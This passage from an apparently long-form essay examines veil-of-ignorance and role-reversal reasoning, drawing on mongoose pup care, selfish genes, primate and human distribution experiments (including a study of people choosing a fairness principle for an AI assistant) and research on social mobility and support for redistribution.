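Reversal matters much more to a weak person who has hardly anyone else to deal with. She gets almost nothing if the strong always propose, but 38% if she has one chance in four of proposing. As with random roles, reversal helps her by improving her outside option. It can't do so if she can't refuse, or if refusing doesn't give her another chance.

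Role reversal also explains why the strong person's offers approach half. A weak person who is free to leave gets roughly what she could get elsewhere, and with another weak person she would average half, because either of them may propose. If her only alternative were to work alone for a fifth of what a pair would share, the strong person's offer would be about a fifth, provided she lost little by waiting.

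The stronger person's fear of becoming weak does not affect any of these offers, just as it did not when roles were assigned at random.

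## Animals that cannot tell whose offspring they are raising

The proposers in these bargaining models know they hold the stronger position when they make an offer, but some animal mothers don't know whether their own young are in a strong or weak position. Banded mongooses are small African carnivores that live in groups of about 10 to 30. Around four times a year, all the pregnant females in a group give birth in one underground den, usually on the same night. An average litter has five mothers, and apparently none of them can tell which pups are hers. A mother in good condition therefore doesn't know whether her own pup is one of the big ones or the small ones.

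Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues (2021), in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, tested whether this ignorance leads mothers to distribute care in a way that reduces inequality among the pups. In seven wild groups in Uganda, they gave half of the pregnant females an average of 50 grams of cooked egg a day and gave the others none. The experiment covered 34 breeding attempts over three years, with 101 fed and 97 unfed pregnancies.

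The fed mothers gained 24% in weight during pregnancy, compared with 15% for the unfed mothers. The fed mothers' pups were probably bigger too. Nobody could weigh the pups at birth because they spend their first month underground, but estimates from a growth model averaged 165 grams for the pups of fed mothers and 142 grams for the others.

When the pups come out of the den, each pairs with an adult "escort", which feeds and protects it for about two months and gives almost no food to any other pup. Fed mothers did more escorting than unfed mothers, and they gave the extra care to the pups of unfed mothers rather than their own. Unfed mothers showed no preference. As a result, the pups of unfed mothers caught up in weight. They averaged 299 grams at 30 days, against 316 for the pups of fed mothers, but 421 grams against 414 at 60 to 90 days. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference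 between the two groups in survival to one year.

The evidence that the smaller pups caught up is fairly strong. The evidence about whom the fed mothers chose is weaker, with a sample of 21 and a *p*-value of 0.02, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

### Why the better-fed mother takes the smaller pup

Marshall and colleagues explain the result with a model of two unrelated mothers who each have one pup and must each raise one of the two pups. A pup's final size *s* is its size at birth plus the care it receives. Its chance of survival is *s*(1 − *s*/2), so each extra bit of care helps a small pup more than a large one. Giving an amount of care *y* reduces the mother's payoff by *ky*², where *k* is lower for a mother in good condition.

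A mother who knows which pup is hers raises that one. If she can't tell, either pup is equally likely to be hers, and her expected success is

½(survival of one pup + survival of the other) − *ky*².

In one of the paper's examples, the pups start at sizes 0.3 and 0.1, and *k* is 0.5 for the well-fed mother and 1.5 for the other. If each mother then gives whatever amount of care is best for her, the outcomes are:

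| Who raises the small pup | Final size of large pup | Final size of small pup | Well-fed mother's success | Other mother's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed mother | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.305 |
| Other mother | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.270 | 0.272 |

Both mothers do better if the well-fed one raises the small pup. She loses little by providing care, the small pup benefits most from it, and that pup may be her own. She gains only about 2%, though, while the other mother gains about 12%.

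The agreement breaks down when the differences between the mothers and between the pups are smaller. With pups of sizes 0.25 and 0.15 and *k* at 0.75 and 1.25, each mother would do better by raising the larger pup. If the stronger mother raises it, care makes the pups slightly more unequal. This fits ordinary litters, where larger pups receive more escorting than smaller ones. Ignorance of parentage therefore reduces inequality among mongoose pups only when some mothers are much better off than others. The experiment didn't test how much better off they must be, since it gave all the fed mothers about the same amount of food.

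Marshall and colleagues call their model Rawlsian, but the mothers in it maximise an average, as Harsanyi's chooser does. Under Rawls's maximin rule, the stronger mother would raise the smaller pup in both examples.

The model also requires much less than hunters' insurance arrangements do. A mother who helps the small pup doesn't have to wait for a reversal or rely on anyone's gratitude, because she benefits at once if the pup is hers. Link therefore needs no separate mechanism, and neither does coverage, since she can't leave out other mothers' pups without knowing which ones they are.

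Kinship is the obvious rival explanation, because females in a group are often related. A well-fed mother might recognise her own pup and still prefer to help a needier young relative. Marshall and colleagues calculated how closely related the mothers would have to be for natural selection to favour this. Even if one pup were three times the size of the other, relatedness would have to be about 0.7, higher than the 0.5 between full siblings. The median relatedness between females was 0.24, and the largest pup in a litter was typically only 1.4 times the size of the smallest. Female escorts and their pups had a median relatedness of 0.11.

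### What mothers do when they can tell

Mongoose mothers are far less generous when the timing of births reveals parentage. Hodge, Bell and Cant (2010), in *Reproductive competition and the evolution of extreme birth synchrony*, found that all the females gave birth on the same night in 64% of breeding attempts. In the rest, the litters born first were much less likely to survive their first week than those born later, probably because a female who hasn't yet given birth can kill any pup in the den without risk to her own. Observers rarely see these killings, which happen underground, so Hodge and colleagues inferred most of them from the pattern of deaths.

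Giving birth late is also dangerous for the pups. When two sets of pups from the same breeding attempt emerged at different times, the later ones averaged 162 grams when the earlier ones averaged 239. Only 30% of the later pups survived to three months, compared with 55% of the earlier ones, but with just seven litters that difference could be due to chance.

In *Policing of reproduction by hidden threats in a cooperative mammal*, Cant, Nichols and colleagues (2014) used contraceptive injections over seven years to change which females had pups. Their results suggest that older, dominant females use the threat of infanticide to deter younger ones from breeding, and that a younger female can escape the threat by giving birth on the same day as they do. According to a University of Exeter news release, females then can't tell whose pups are whose, so one who kills pups may kill her own.

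An old female will never be young again, so she need not fear ending up in a younger female's position. The younger females are safe because she cannot tell their pups from hers. They create this uncertainty themselves by timing their births to coincide with hers, and it protects them only while she has pups of her own in the den.

*Kin discrimination via odour in the cooperatively breeding banded mongoose* describes evidence that adult mongooses distinguish closer from more distant kin when they drive females out of the group and when they choose mates. They seem to lack information about relatedness only for pups. Vitikainen and colleagues found in *Biased escorts* (2017) that a pup's sex, not its relatedness to the adult, explained which pups adults cared for.

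### Genes that share a body

A much older veil of ignorance operates in every sexually reproducing animal. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass only one of them to each sperm or egg. Meiosis, the process that makes sperm and eggs, is usually fair, giving each copy a 50% chance of ending up in any one of them. *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance* (Okasha, 2012) compares this to Harsanyi's argument. A gene with a fixed half share can increase its numbers only by increasing the total number of successful sperm or eggs, which also benefits every other gene in the body.

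Some genes break the rule and get into more than half. In Okasha's example, an animal with two ordinary genes produces 10 successful sperm or eggs. One cheating gene reduces this to 9, and two reduce it to 8. When the cheating gene is paired with an ordinary one, it gets into 6 of the 9. Each gene then leaves the following number of copies:

| Gene | Its partner | Copies if meiosis is fair | Copies if the cheat succeeds |
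|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Cheating | 4 | 4 |
| Cheating | Ordinary | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ordinary | Cheating | 4.5 | 3 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 5 | 5 |

If meiosis is fair, the ordinary gene leaves half a copy more than the cheating gene whichever partner it has, so the harmful gene dies out. If the cheat succeeds, the cheating gene leaves one copy more with either partner. It takes over the population, and every animal ends up producing 8 instead of 10. This is the Prisoners' Dilemma again. (Okasha reports that the cheating gene would level off at about 45%, but with these numbers nothing stops it.)

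Cheating genes are nevertheless the exception. Most other genes lose out when cheating lowers total reproduction, and they gain nothing from it, so selection favours any that restore an even split. In fruit flies, for example, one pair of neighbouring genes cheats by producing a toxin that disables sperm without the antidote. If the chromosomes are shuffled more often, the two genes are more often separated, and the toxin becomes as likely to disable sperm that carry the toxin gene as sperm that don't. The veil lasts because the many genes that benefit from it can suppress the few that could escape it.

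Fair meiosis equalises the chances of an animal's two genes, not their results. Okasha points out that their interests would align just as well if a single coin toss gave all of the animal's sperm or eggs to one of them, even though the other would leave no copies.

### Insect workers and one another's eggs

In bees, ants and wasps, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so workers can have sons without mating. In many species, other workers destroy these eggs and spare the queen's, which biologists call worker policing. Queller and Strassmann (2013), in *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation*, list nepotism among the conflicts that ignorance can reduce. According to Marshall and colleagues, who cite that paper, workers help to raise one another's offspring when they are uncertain how closely they are related, but kill them when they can tell a worker's egg from a queen's.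 Lutz (2013), in *Ignorance is sometimes bliss*, says that honeybees also treat full and half siblings alike because they cannot distinguish them.

Policing is weaker evidence than the mongoose killings, because workers may police for reasons other than kinship. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes research that attributes policing largely to the harm egg-laying workers do to the colony's efficiency. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers hardly ever lay eggs while they have a fertile queen, so there is little to police. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that these ants may simply destroy any egg that seems unfamiliar.

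### Ignorance does not always increase cooperation

It is tempting to conclude that animals cooperate more the less they know about their relatives. Faria and Gardner (2020), in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?*, show that this doesn't follow. In their model, animals live in groups, and those that cooperate less than their neighbours get a larger share of the group's success. If the average relatedness in a group is *r*, selection favours a level of cooperation equal to

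*r* / [*r* + *β*(1 − *r*)],

where *β* measures how quickly an animal's share falls as it becomes more cooperative than the others. Suppose half of the groups have a relatedness of 0.2 and half have 0.8. Animals that can't tell which kind of group they are in cooperate at the level suited to the average, 0.5. The formula gives these levels:

| *β* | Cannot tell: all groups | Can tell: distant relatives | Can tell: close relatives | Can tell: average |
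|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 89% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 67% | 39% |

Ignorance of relatedness raises average cooperation in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row, and Faria and Gardner see no general reason to expect either result more than the other. But in every row, animals living among distant relatives receive more cooperation when nobody can tell how distant they are. A veil of ignorance therefore helps those whom others would neglect without it, even when it reduces cooperation overall.

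### Whether other animals object to unequal shares

Researchers have often put people behind artificial veils of ignorance, asking them to choose a division without knowing which share they will get. *Choices behind the veil of ignorance in Formosan macaques* (Lu, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) was apparently the first study to try this with other primates. A monkey chose between two trays, each holding four portions of grapes for itself and a partner. One tray split the portions evenly, and the other split them three to one. The experimenters then spun the chosen tray, so the monkey could not know in advance which side it would get.

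The monkeys chose the equal tray 34% of the time when a partner was present, and 23% of the time when they were alone and the other side's grapes went to nobody. The difference was in the same direction in all 19 pairs. Even with a partner present, they took the gamble about two thirds of the time, whereas a follower of maximin would always have chosen the equal tray.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much each monkey disliked getting less than its partner. Behind the veil, the monkeys that disliked it more, which tended to be the heavier ones, moved further towards the equal tray. Their apparent impartiality may therefore come from not wanting to end up with less. However, only four monkeys made the choices, and they did the trials without a partner first, so they may just have become more cautious over time.

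The idea that animals dislike getting less than others owes much to a 2003 experiment in which capuchin monkeys refused cucumber when a partner received grapes. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, reanalysed the original data from 23 such studies, covering 18 species and 60,430 observations. Animals were not significantly more likely to refuse food when a partner was treated better (*p* = 0.09). They did refuse more often when they could see better food than they were getting, but whether a partner received that food made no detectable difference. This suggests that the animals were disappointed with their own food rather than comparing themselves with the partner.

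The meta-analysis left out experiments in which animals choose between two divisions, so it doesn't directly contradict the macaque results. Ritov and colleagues also accept that some species may object to inequality in other settings. But the mongooses' behaviour doesn't depend on whether animals object to inequality, because a well-fed mother can find the neediest pup by its size or begging, without comparing shares.

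## Experiments in which people divide money without knowing their own place

Experimenters can easily create the uncertainty that the role-reversal argument requires. They ask people to choose a rule or a division of money, then draw lots for the places. They enforce whatever the participants choose and apply it to everyone in the group, so participants don't have to earn protection by behaving well beforehand and can't limit it to a favoured few. The experiments therefore test only how people choose when they might end up in the weaker position.

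Some experimenters ask a group to agree on a rule for distributing incomes. Others have each person divide money before learning whether they will give or receive it. A cheaper method is to ask people to imagine that they could be anyone affected by a decision, though their own position is not at stake.

### Groups that choose a rule

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested Rawls's prediction that people behind a veil would unanimously choose the rule that does the most for the worst off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, extended the research to 98 groups of five students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. They presented four rules, though groups could also propose their own:

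- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible without letting anyone fall below a floor
- make the average as high as possible without letting the gap between richest and poorest exceed a limit

Participants first practised on sample distributions of yearly household income, such as these:

| Distribution | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class | Average if classes are equally large |
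|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Rawls's rule selects distribution 4. If the classes are equally large, distribution 1 has the highest average, and a floor of $14,000 leads to distribution 3. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by $3,000.

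Most groups had to agree unanimously by secret ballot, and their discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. In most of the experiments, chance then decided which income each person got. Of the 81 groups that settled on a rule, about three quarters chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Seven other groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree, but the experimenters there had asked them to vote after five minutes. The experimenters imposed a floor on the remaining ten groups.

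A floor was the most common choice in all four places, although Poland was under communist rule at the time and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. The groups disagreed more about how high the floor should be. In North America they set it at about $11,000 on average, a little above the poverty line of $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used. In Warsaw the average was nearly $20,000.

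Rawls's rule clearly did badly. The result is weaker evidence against Harsanyi's rule than it seems, because his rule maximises average welfare rather than average income, and an extra $1,000 usually adds more to a poor household's welfare than to a rich one's. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their welfare, distribution 3 has the highest average welfare in the table. A group following Harsanyi's rule might therefore vote for a floor too.

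The students discussed more than the payoffs. Some worried that people without a floor would starve or turn to crime, and others worried that a high floor would discourage work. One student wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Another expected to earn a great deal after the age of fifty. These students knew a lot about their real prospects, and their opinions about welfare may have mattered more to them than a few dollars in a laboratory. Their choices also don't show whether they wanted a floor for themselves or for other people.

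### Insurance or concern for others

In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Hörisch (2008) separated these two motives by having people make the same choice with and without another person. The participants were 167 students in Mannheim, Germany. Each decided how many of 12 one-euro points a giver should transfer to a receiver. The receiver got only half of what was transferred, so a transfer of 8 left both people with 4.

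In the ordinary dictator game, participants knew they were the giver. In the veil version, they chose first, and a random draw then made them either the giver or the receiver. In the solitary version, the same kind of draw decided which of the two amounts they got, but nobody received the other amount. Any transfer in the solitary version must therefore be insurance against drawing the smaller amount. The veil version carries no greater risk, so any additional transfer there must come from concern for the other person.

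If a participant transfers *x* points behind the veil, his average payoff is

½(12 − *x*) + ½(*x*/2) = 6 − *x*/4.

Each transferred point lowers his average payoff by a quarter of a point. The receiver gains only half of what the giver loses, so the threshold *c* / (*b* + *c*) is two thirds, which is higher than his even chance of being the receiver. Someone who cared only about his own average payoff would transfer nothing. Someone whose satisfaction rose with the square root of his payoff would transfer 4 points, to be sure of at least 2. A self-interested person would transfer 8 only if he cared about nothing but the worst outcome.

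The loss is essential to the design. Without a loss on transfers, anyone even slightly averse to risk would choose an equal split even when alone, so adding a second person could not make them more generous.

Participants transferred these average numbers of points:

| Version | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant knows he or she is the giver | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Role unknown, nobody else involved | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
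| Role unknown, second person involved | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The veil more than doubled transfers, from 1.6 to 3.5 points. But people transferred 3.1 points even when they had only themselves to protect, so the presence of a second person added only 0.4. That difference was not statistically significant when Hörisch compared the two sets of choices as a whole (*p* = 0.20), but a more sensitive test on the 131 people who made both choices gave *p* = 0.04.

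Women were responsible for nearly all of the increase. They transferred 1.3 points more when a second person was involved, while the average for men hardly changed. Still, 24% of the men transferred more when someone else was involved, and 23% transferred less, perhaps because the men in this second group cared more about the two people's total than about equality. With only 40 women in the veil version, the size of the sex difference is uncertain. In the journal version, published under the author's later name, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) concludes more generally that many participants wanted equality both as insurance and for its own sake.

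Behind the veil of ignorance, only 14% of participants chose the equal split that Rawls's rule requires, and 28% chose to transfer nothing. Most of those who chose the equal split had not done so when alone, so they did not need to be extremely risk-averse to choose it.

Rawls's answer, maximin, is much more popular when dividing money equally does not reduce the total. Hörisch describes a 1979 experiment by R. C. Curtis in which people divided three dollars between a high scorer and a low scorer on a test of motor skill. 13% followed maximin when they knew which scorer they were, and 52% did when they didn't know. The total was fixed, so even a slightly cautious person had a reason to choose equal shares.

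### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant rather than for a society. They ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields of different density, and the assistant could help some of them. The other three players were bots, but in four of the five studies the researchers presented them as people.

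Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant to follow. It could collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would turn an even split into a 72% majority. The first study produced a figure of 9.3, but it had only 239 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 38.

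The fifth study labeled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their results only in charts. The veil then had no clear effect (*p* = 0.21). Perhaps people need to read the word "disadvantaged" before they think about fairness, or perhaps 235 participants were too few to reveal a modest effect.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness mattered much more than risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when giving their reasons accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of fairness, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged will naturally describe that as fair.

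The fourth study comes closer to Hörisch's solitary version, because the researchers told its 253 participants that the other players were bots. The veil still multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 4.5, though the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). No other person could benefit, so self-protection is an obvious explanation. However, some participants gave fairness as their reason, and they may have been applying a habit from dealing with people.

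In all five studies, the veil affects the people who choose the principle. The assistant has no field of its own, so it has nothing to insure against.

### Imagining that one could be anyone

A veil of ignorance can also make people less protective of the person in the greatest danger. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a bridge into its path, and relatively few people approve of pushing. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) first asked some participants to imagine they were equally likely to be any of the six and to say what they would selfishly want. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of survival, compared with one in six otherwise. These participants then judged the ordinary dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

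Huang and colleagues ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Reasoning as if they did not know their own place also led people to favour the greater total benefit in a medical dilemma, in a policy for self-driving cars, and in a choice between giving real money to a more or a less effective charity.

One of the experiments, with 735 people, tested whether equal chances were necessary. Participants considered a self-driving car that had to either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Some imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, so they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. Others imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but those with equal chances were more likely to approve of a car that saved the nine pedestrians.

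Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, connect veil-of-ignorance reasoning with how accessible other people's perspectives are. But Huang and colleagues report that neither general perspective-taking nor anchoring, in which an earlier answer pulls a later one towards it, explains their results. Insurance is not a direct explanation either, since the participants did not expect to be on a footbridge above a runaway trolley.

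The formula for role reversal gives the answer that most people reach when they do the exercise. If one life counts as much as another, *b* equals *c*, and a norm against pushing is worth having only if the chance of being the person on the bridge is more than one half, but that chance is one sixth. Behind a veil, a small minority's interests count only in proportion to its numbers and to what its members stand to lose.

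These experiments support Harsanyi's principle of maximizing average welfare, but they are not a fair test of Rawls's maximin principle, which favors the option with the best outcome for the worst-off person. In the footbridge dilemma, someone dies under either option, so maximin provides no basis for choosing between them.

### When people learn their places

Someone who supports a floor purely as insurance has no reason to keep supporting it once he knows he is well above it. If his support lasts, it must have another source, such as a concern for fairness or a wish to be consistent.

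Frohlich and Oppenheimer examined this by having 28 groups work for pay over three rounds. Eighteen groups chose a rule for redistributing earnings before they knew what the task would be, and the experimenters imposed an income floor on the other ten. Participants then corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and their pay rose steeply with the number of corrections. The experimenters taxed and redistributed these earnings according to each group's rule.

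Support for a floor hardly changed. Of 105 people who worked under one, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 at the end. Taxpayers' average satisfaction was 3.98 before the first round and 4.00 after the last, while transfer recipients' rose from 3.57 to 3.71.

The taxpayers didn't work less either. In groups that had chosen their rule, they averaged 7.5 corrections in the first round and 8.3 in the last, while recipients improved from 3.7 to 5.4. But where the experimenters had imposed the floor, recipients averaged 3.2 in the first round and 3.1 in the last. Because recipients in the two kinds of group had done about equally well in the first round, Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute the later difference to choosing the rule combined with the experience of working under it.

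Those who found that they were advantaged therefore did not withdraw their support for the floor, but it cost them little. Although Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe some of the transfers as sizeable, a floor of $11,000 a year came to only about $1.30 a round on their pay scale. It would have added less than 60 cents to the pay of someone who corrected three mistakes, while someone who corrected seven earned $5.50 before tax. The participants also could not vote the floor out. They could only rank it and say how satisfied they were.

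After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle he or she would choose for another round. Some participants had chosen help for the disadvantaged, had received that help, and then learned that they had one of the better fields. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start.

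Weidinger and colleagues take the difference between 66% and 30% as evidence that choices made behind a veil last longer. The difference may also reflect who made the original choice. A person who knows he has a poor field can choose to help the disadvantaged purely out of self-interest, and would probably drop that choice once he got a better field. People behind the veil couldn't be sure that the same choice would benefit them, so those who made it probably included more people who already cared about fairness.

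People who chose the largest total harvest were no more likely to keep to that principle if they had chosen it behind the veil. Among those who benefited from it and then got a poor field, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to it, compared with 33% of those who had chosen without the veil.

The extra round was hypothetical, so people could keep to their principle without losing money. When participants knew that the other players were bots, the veil made no clear difference to whether they kept to their choice (*p* = 0.21). That study was small, but its result is what one would expect if people keep to a protective rule for the sake of those it protects.

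## Expected social mobility and support for redistribution

Unlike participants in veil-of-ignorance experiments, voters know roughly where they stand today, but they are much less sure where they or their children will be in twenty years. Their prospects affect whether redistribution (taxing people with higher incomes to support people with lower ones) is in their interest. Someone who is comfortable but might become poor has a reason to support it as insurance. Someone who earns less than the average but expects to rise above it has a reason to oppose redistribution, because they would later have to pay for it.

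Both people are reasoning about role reversal. A person who is weak today but expects to be strong on most future occasions has a low chance of reversal, *q*, so a norm that protects the weak may harm him more than it helps him.

### The prospect of upward mobility

In 1972 Senator George McGovern, a US presidential candidate, proposed very high inheritance taxes, and blue-collar workers protested. The economist Arthur Okun thought they wanted their children to have a chance at the big prizes. Bénabou and Ok (2001), in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, repeat this story and ask whether such voters must be fooling themselves. It seems they must be, because if incomes simply drift towards the average, people below it get closer but never pass it.

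Bénabou and Ok show that these voters can be right if expected future income is a concave function of present income. This means that people who earn more today can expect to earn more later, but each extra dollar today adds less to later income than the one before. Suppose three people earn 9, 36 and 64, and each person's income in the next period is the square root of his present income:

| | Income today | Income next period |
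|---|---|---|
| Low earner | 9 | 3 |
| Middle earner | 36 | 6 |
| High earner | 64 | 8 |
| Average | 36.3 | 5.7 |

The middle earner's income is slightly below the average today and slightly above it in the next period. He would therefore gain a third of a unit if the three people shared today's incomes equally, but lose a third of a unit if they shared the next period's incomes equally.

Everyone's income shrinks in this example only because of the square roots. Multiplying the later incomes by about 6.4 restores the average to 36.3 and gives the middle earner 38.5. Equal sharing in both periods would then bring him 0.3 today and cost him 2.1 later. This result depends on concavity. If everyone's income moved halfway towards the average instead, the middle earner would have 36.2 in the next period, which is still below the average, so he would still gain from sharing.

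If this process continued, incomes would become more and more equal. In real societies luck keeps creating new high and low incomes, so Bénabou and Ok also built a model with luck, in which people earn $16,000, $36,000 or $91,000. A middle earner has a 38.5% chance of falling to the lowest income in the next period and a 31.5% chance of rising to the highest. His expected income is about $45,600, above the overall average of about $41,900. In every period, 77% of people earn less than the average, yet two thirds of the whole population expect to earn more than the average in the next period, even though everyone knows the true odds. This can happen because a few very large incomes pull up the average, and everyone in the middle has a reasonable chance of getting one.

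### How much risk people will accept

The argument also requires policies to last. Otherwise, voters could take the benefits of redistribution now and repeal it once they became rich enough to lose money from it. Voters must not be too risk-averse either, or they might support redistribution as protection against a fall in income.

If a middle earner's satisfaction in the three-income model rises with the square root of his income, his uncertain future is worth as much to him as a guaranteed income of about $40,300. Complete sharing would give him $41,900, so he would vote for it even though he expects to earn more without it.

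Economists measure this dislike of risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average income and 0.5 for the man in this example. Middle earners in the model oppose complete sharing only if their coefficient is below 0.35. In another version of the model, where they have a better chance of rising, the limit is 1. Most estimates that Bénabou and Ok cite for real people are between 0.5 and 2.

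Bénabou and Ok then used records of how American families moved between income groups from 1969 to 1976. They estimated what percentage of people would be better off if everyone shared incomes equally, either immediately or at a later date:

| Risk aversion | Now | In 7 years | In 14 years | In 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 62% | 54% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 65% |
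| 0.5 | 63% | 65% | 67% | 81% |

If people don't mind risk, the hope of moving up turns a large majority for redistribution into a narrow majority against it after about twenty years. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the majority for redistribution grows to 81%. Bénabou and Ok conclude that the hope of moving up has a real effect but that the demand for insurance probably outweighs it. The longer forecasts assume that families keep moving between income groups at the same rates, and the calculation ignores any harm that high taxes do to the economy.

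### Who bears the risk

If demand for insurance is so strong, we would expect welfare states to protect people from risk as well as redistribute from rich to poor. In *Reducing Risk as well as Inequality*, Hacker and Rehm (2022) point out that researchers usually measure how much welfare states reduce inequality, even though leading theories of welfare state politics emphasise people's demand for protection from risk. They measure how often people in 21 democracies suffer large income losses and how far the welfare state makes such losses less common. The results can differ from those for inequality. For example, an unemployment benefit that replaces most of an engineer's salary does little to reduce inequality but may keep her from losing her home.

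Support for this insurance depends on how the risk is spread. The norm in the earlier example lowers a strong person's payoff by 1 and raises a weak person's by 9, so it benefits anyone who is weak more than 10% of the time. If 15% of people are weak at any moment and everyone takes equal turns being weak, everyone gains from the norm, and self-interested voters would accept it. If the same 15% are always weak, the other 85% lose from the norm and would vote against it, even though the average chance of being weak is the same.

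*Insecure Alliances* (Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger, 2012) examines attitudes to welfare in the United States and 13 other countries, and argues that they depend partly on whether the people with low incomes are also the people whose incomes are insecure. Support for the welfare state is narrower and opinion more polarised where these are mostly the same people and everyone else feels safe. A recession that threatens better-off workers tends to broaden support. Countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish exactly how much of the difference in attitudes comes from risk.

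### What people expect and what they support

Alesina and La Ferrara (2005), in *Preferences for redistribution in the land of opportunities*, examined whether Americans with better prospects want less redistribution. They used responses from 1978 to 1991 in a regular national survey that asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor. The survey didn't follow people over time, so Alesina and La Ferrara estimated respondents' prospects from a separate study that did. For each tenth of the income distribution, they calculated the chance of being in the top four tenths a year later, then gave each respondent the figure for people with similar incomes in the same state or year.

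Alesina and La Ferrara found that people with the income prospects of the richest tenth were about 8 percentage points less likely to support redistribution than people with the prospects of the poorest tenth, holding present income and other characteristics constant. When they used expected income instead, the difference was 12 to 15 points. General measures of how much incomes move up and down predicted support less well, so people seem to respond to whether they would personally gain or lose rather than to mobility in general. The size of the effect is uncertain because prospects depend so heavily on present income that statistical controls can only partly separate the two.

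The same survey provides some evidence about people whose position had actually worsened. Those who had been unemployed in the past five years were about 9 points more likely to support redistribution. But they weren't surveyed before they lost their jobs, so they may have favoured redistribution all along. People with an unemployed relative were also more supportive. Alesina and La Ferrara think this is partly because unemployment in the family makes people more cautious, but it could also make them more sympathetic to the poor.

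### Making people more pessimistic about mobility

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing what people believe. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*, Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018) asked people in France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States how many of 100 children from the poorest fifth of families would end up in each fifth as adults. Americans thought about 12 would reach the richest fifth, when the actual figure is about 8. French respondents thought 35 would stay in the poorest fifth, when the actual figure is 29.

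Randomly chosen respondents then watched two short animations. One stated that very few poor children ever become rich, and the other that rich children very rarely become poor. The animations gave no figures, so they did not correct people's errors, and they probably made some Europeans who were already too pessimistic less accurate. On average, viewers thought almost 10 more of the 100 poor children would stay at the bottom. More than half of the effect remained when the researchers surveyed some of the Americans again a week later.

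Overall, viewers' support for redistribution did not change significantly. Left-wing viewers became 10 points more likely to call unequal opportunities a very serious problem and wanted slightly more spending on education and health, but not a larger safety net. Right-wing viewers became just as pessimistic about mobility without changing their views on policy. Alesina and colleagues think this is because right-wing viewers distrust the government.

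The experiment is not a good test of self-interest, because its two animations should push self-interested people in opposite directions. A poor person who gives up hope of becoming rich has more reason to support redistribution, while a rich person who learns that his children will almost certainly stay rich has less reason to support it as insurance. The animations were also about children in general, not the viewers' own prospects, so the left-wing response is more likely to reflect concern about fairness.

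### Fear of losing a job to AI

Researchers have also applied the insurance argument to automation. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the usual theory is that workers who feel their jobs are at risk will demand better unemployment benefits, job guarantees or retraining, while workers in safe jobs will not.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that US workers in a representative sample preferred higher taxes and larger government payments if they were more afraid of losing their jobs to robots or AI. Telling workers the risk of job loss in their own occupation changed these preferences, so the link is not only due to anxious people being more left-wing.

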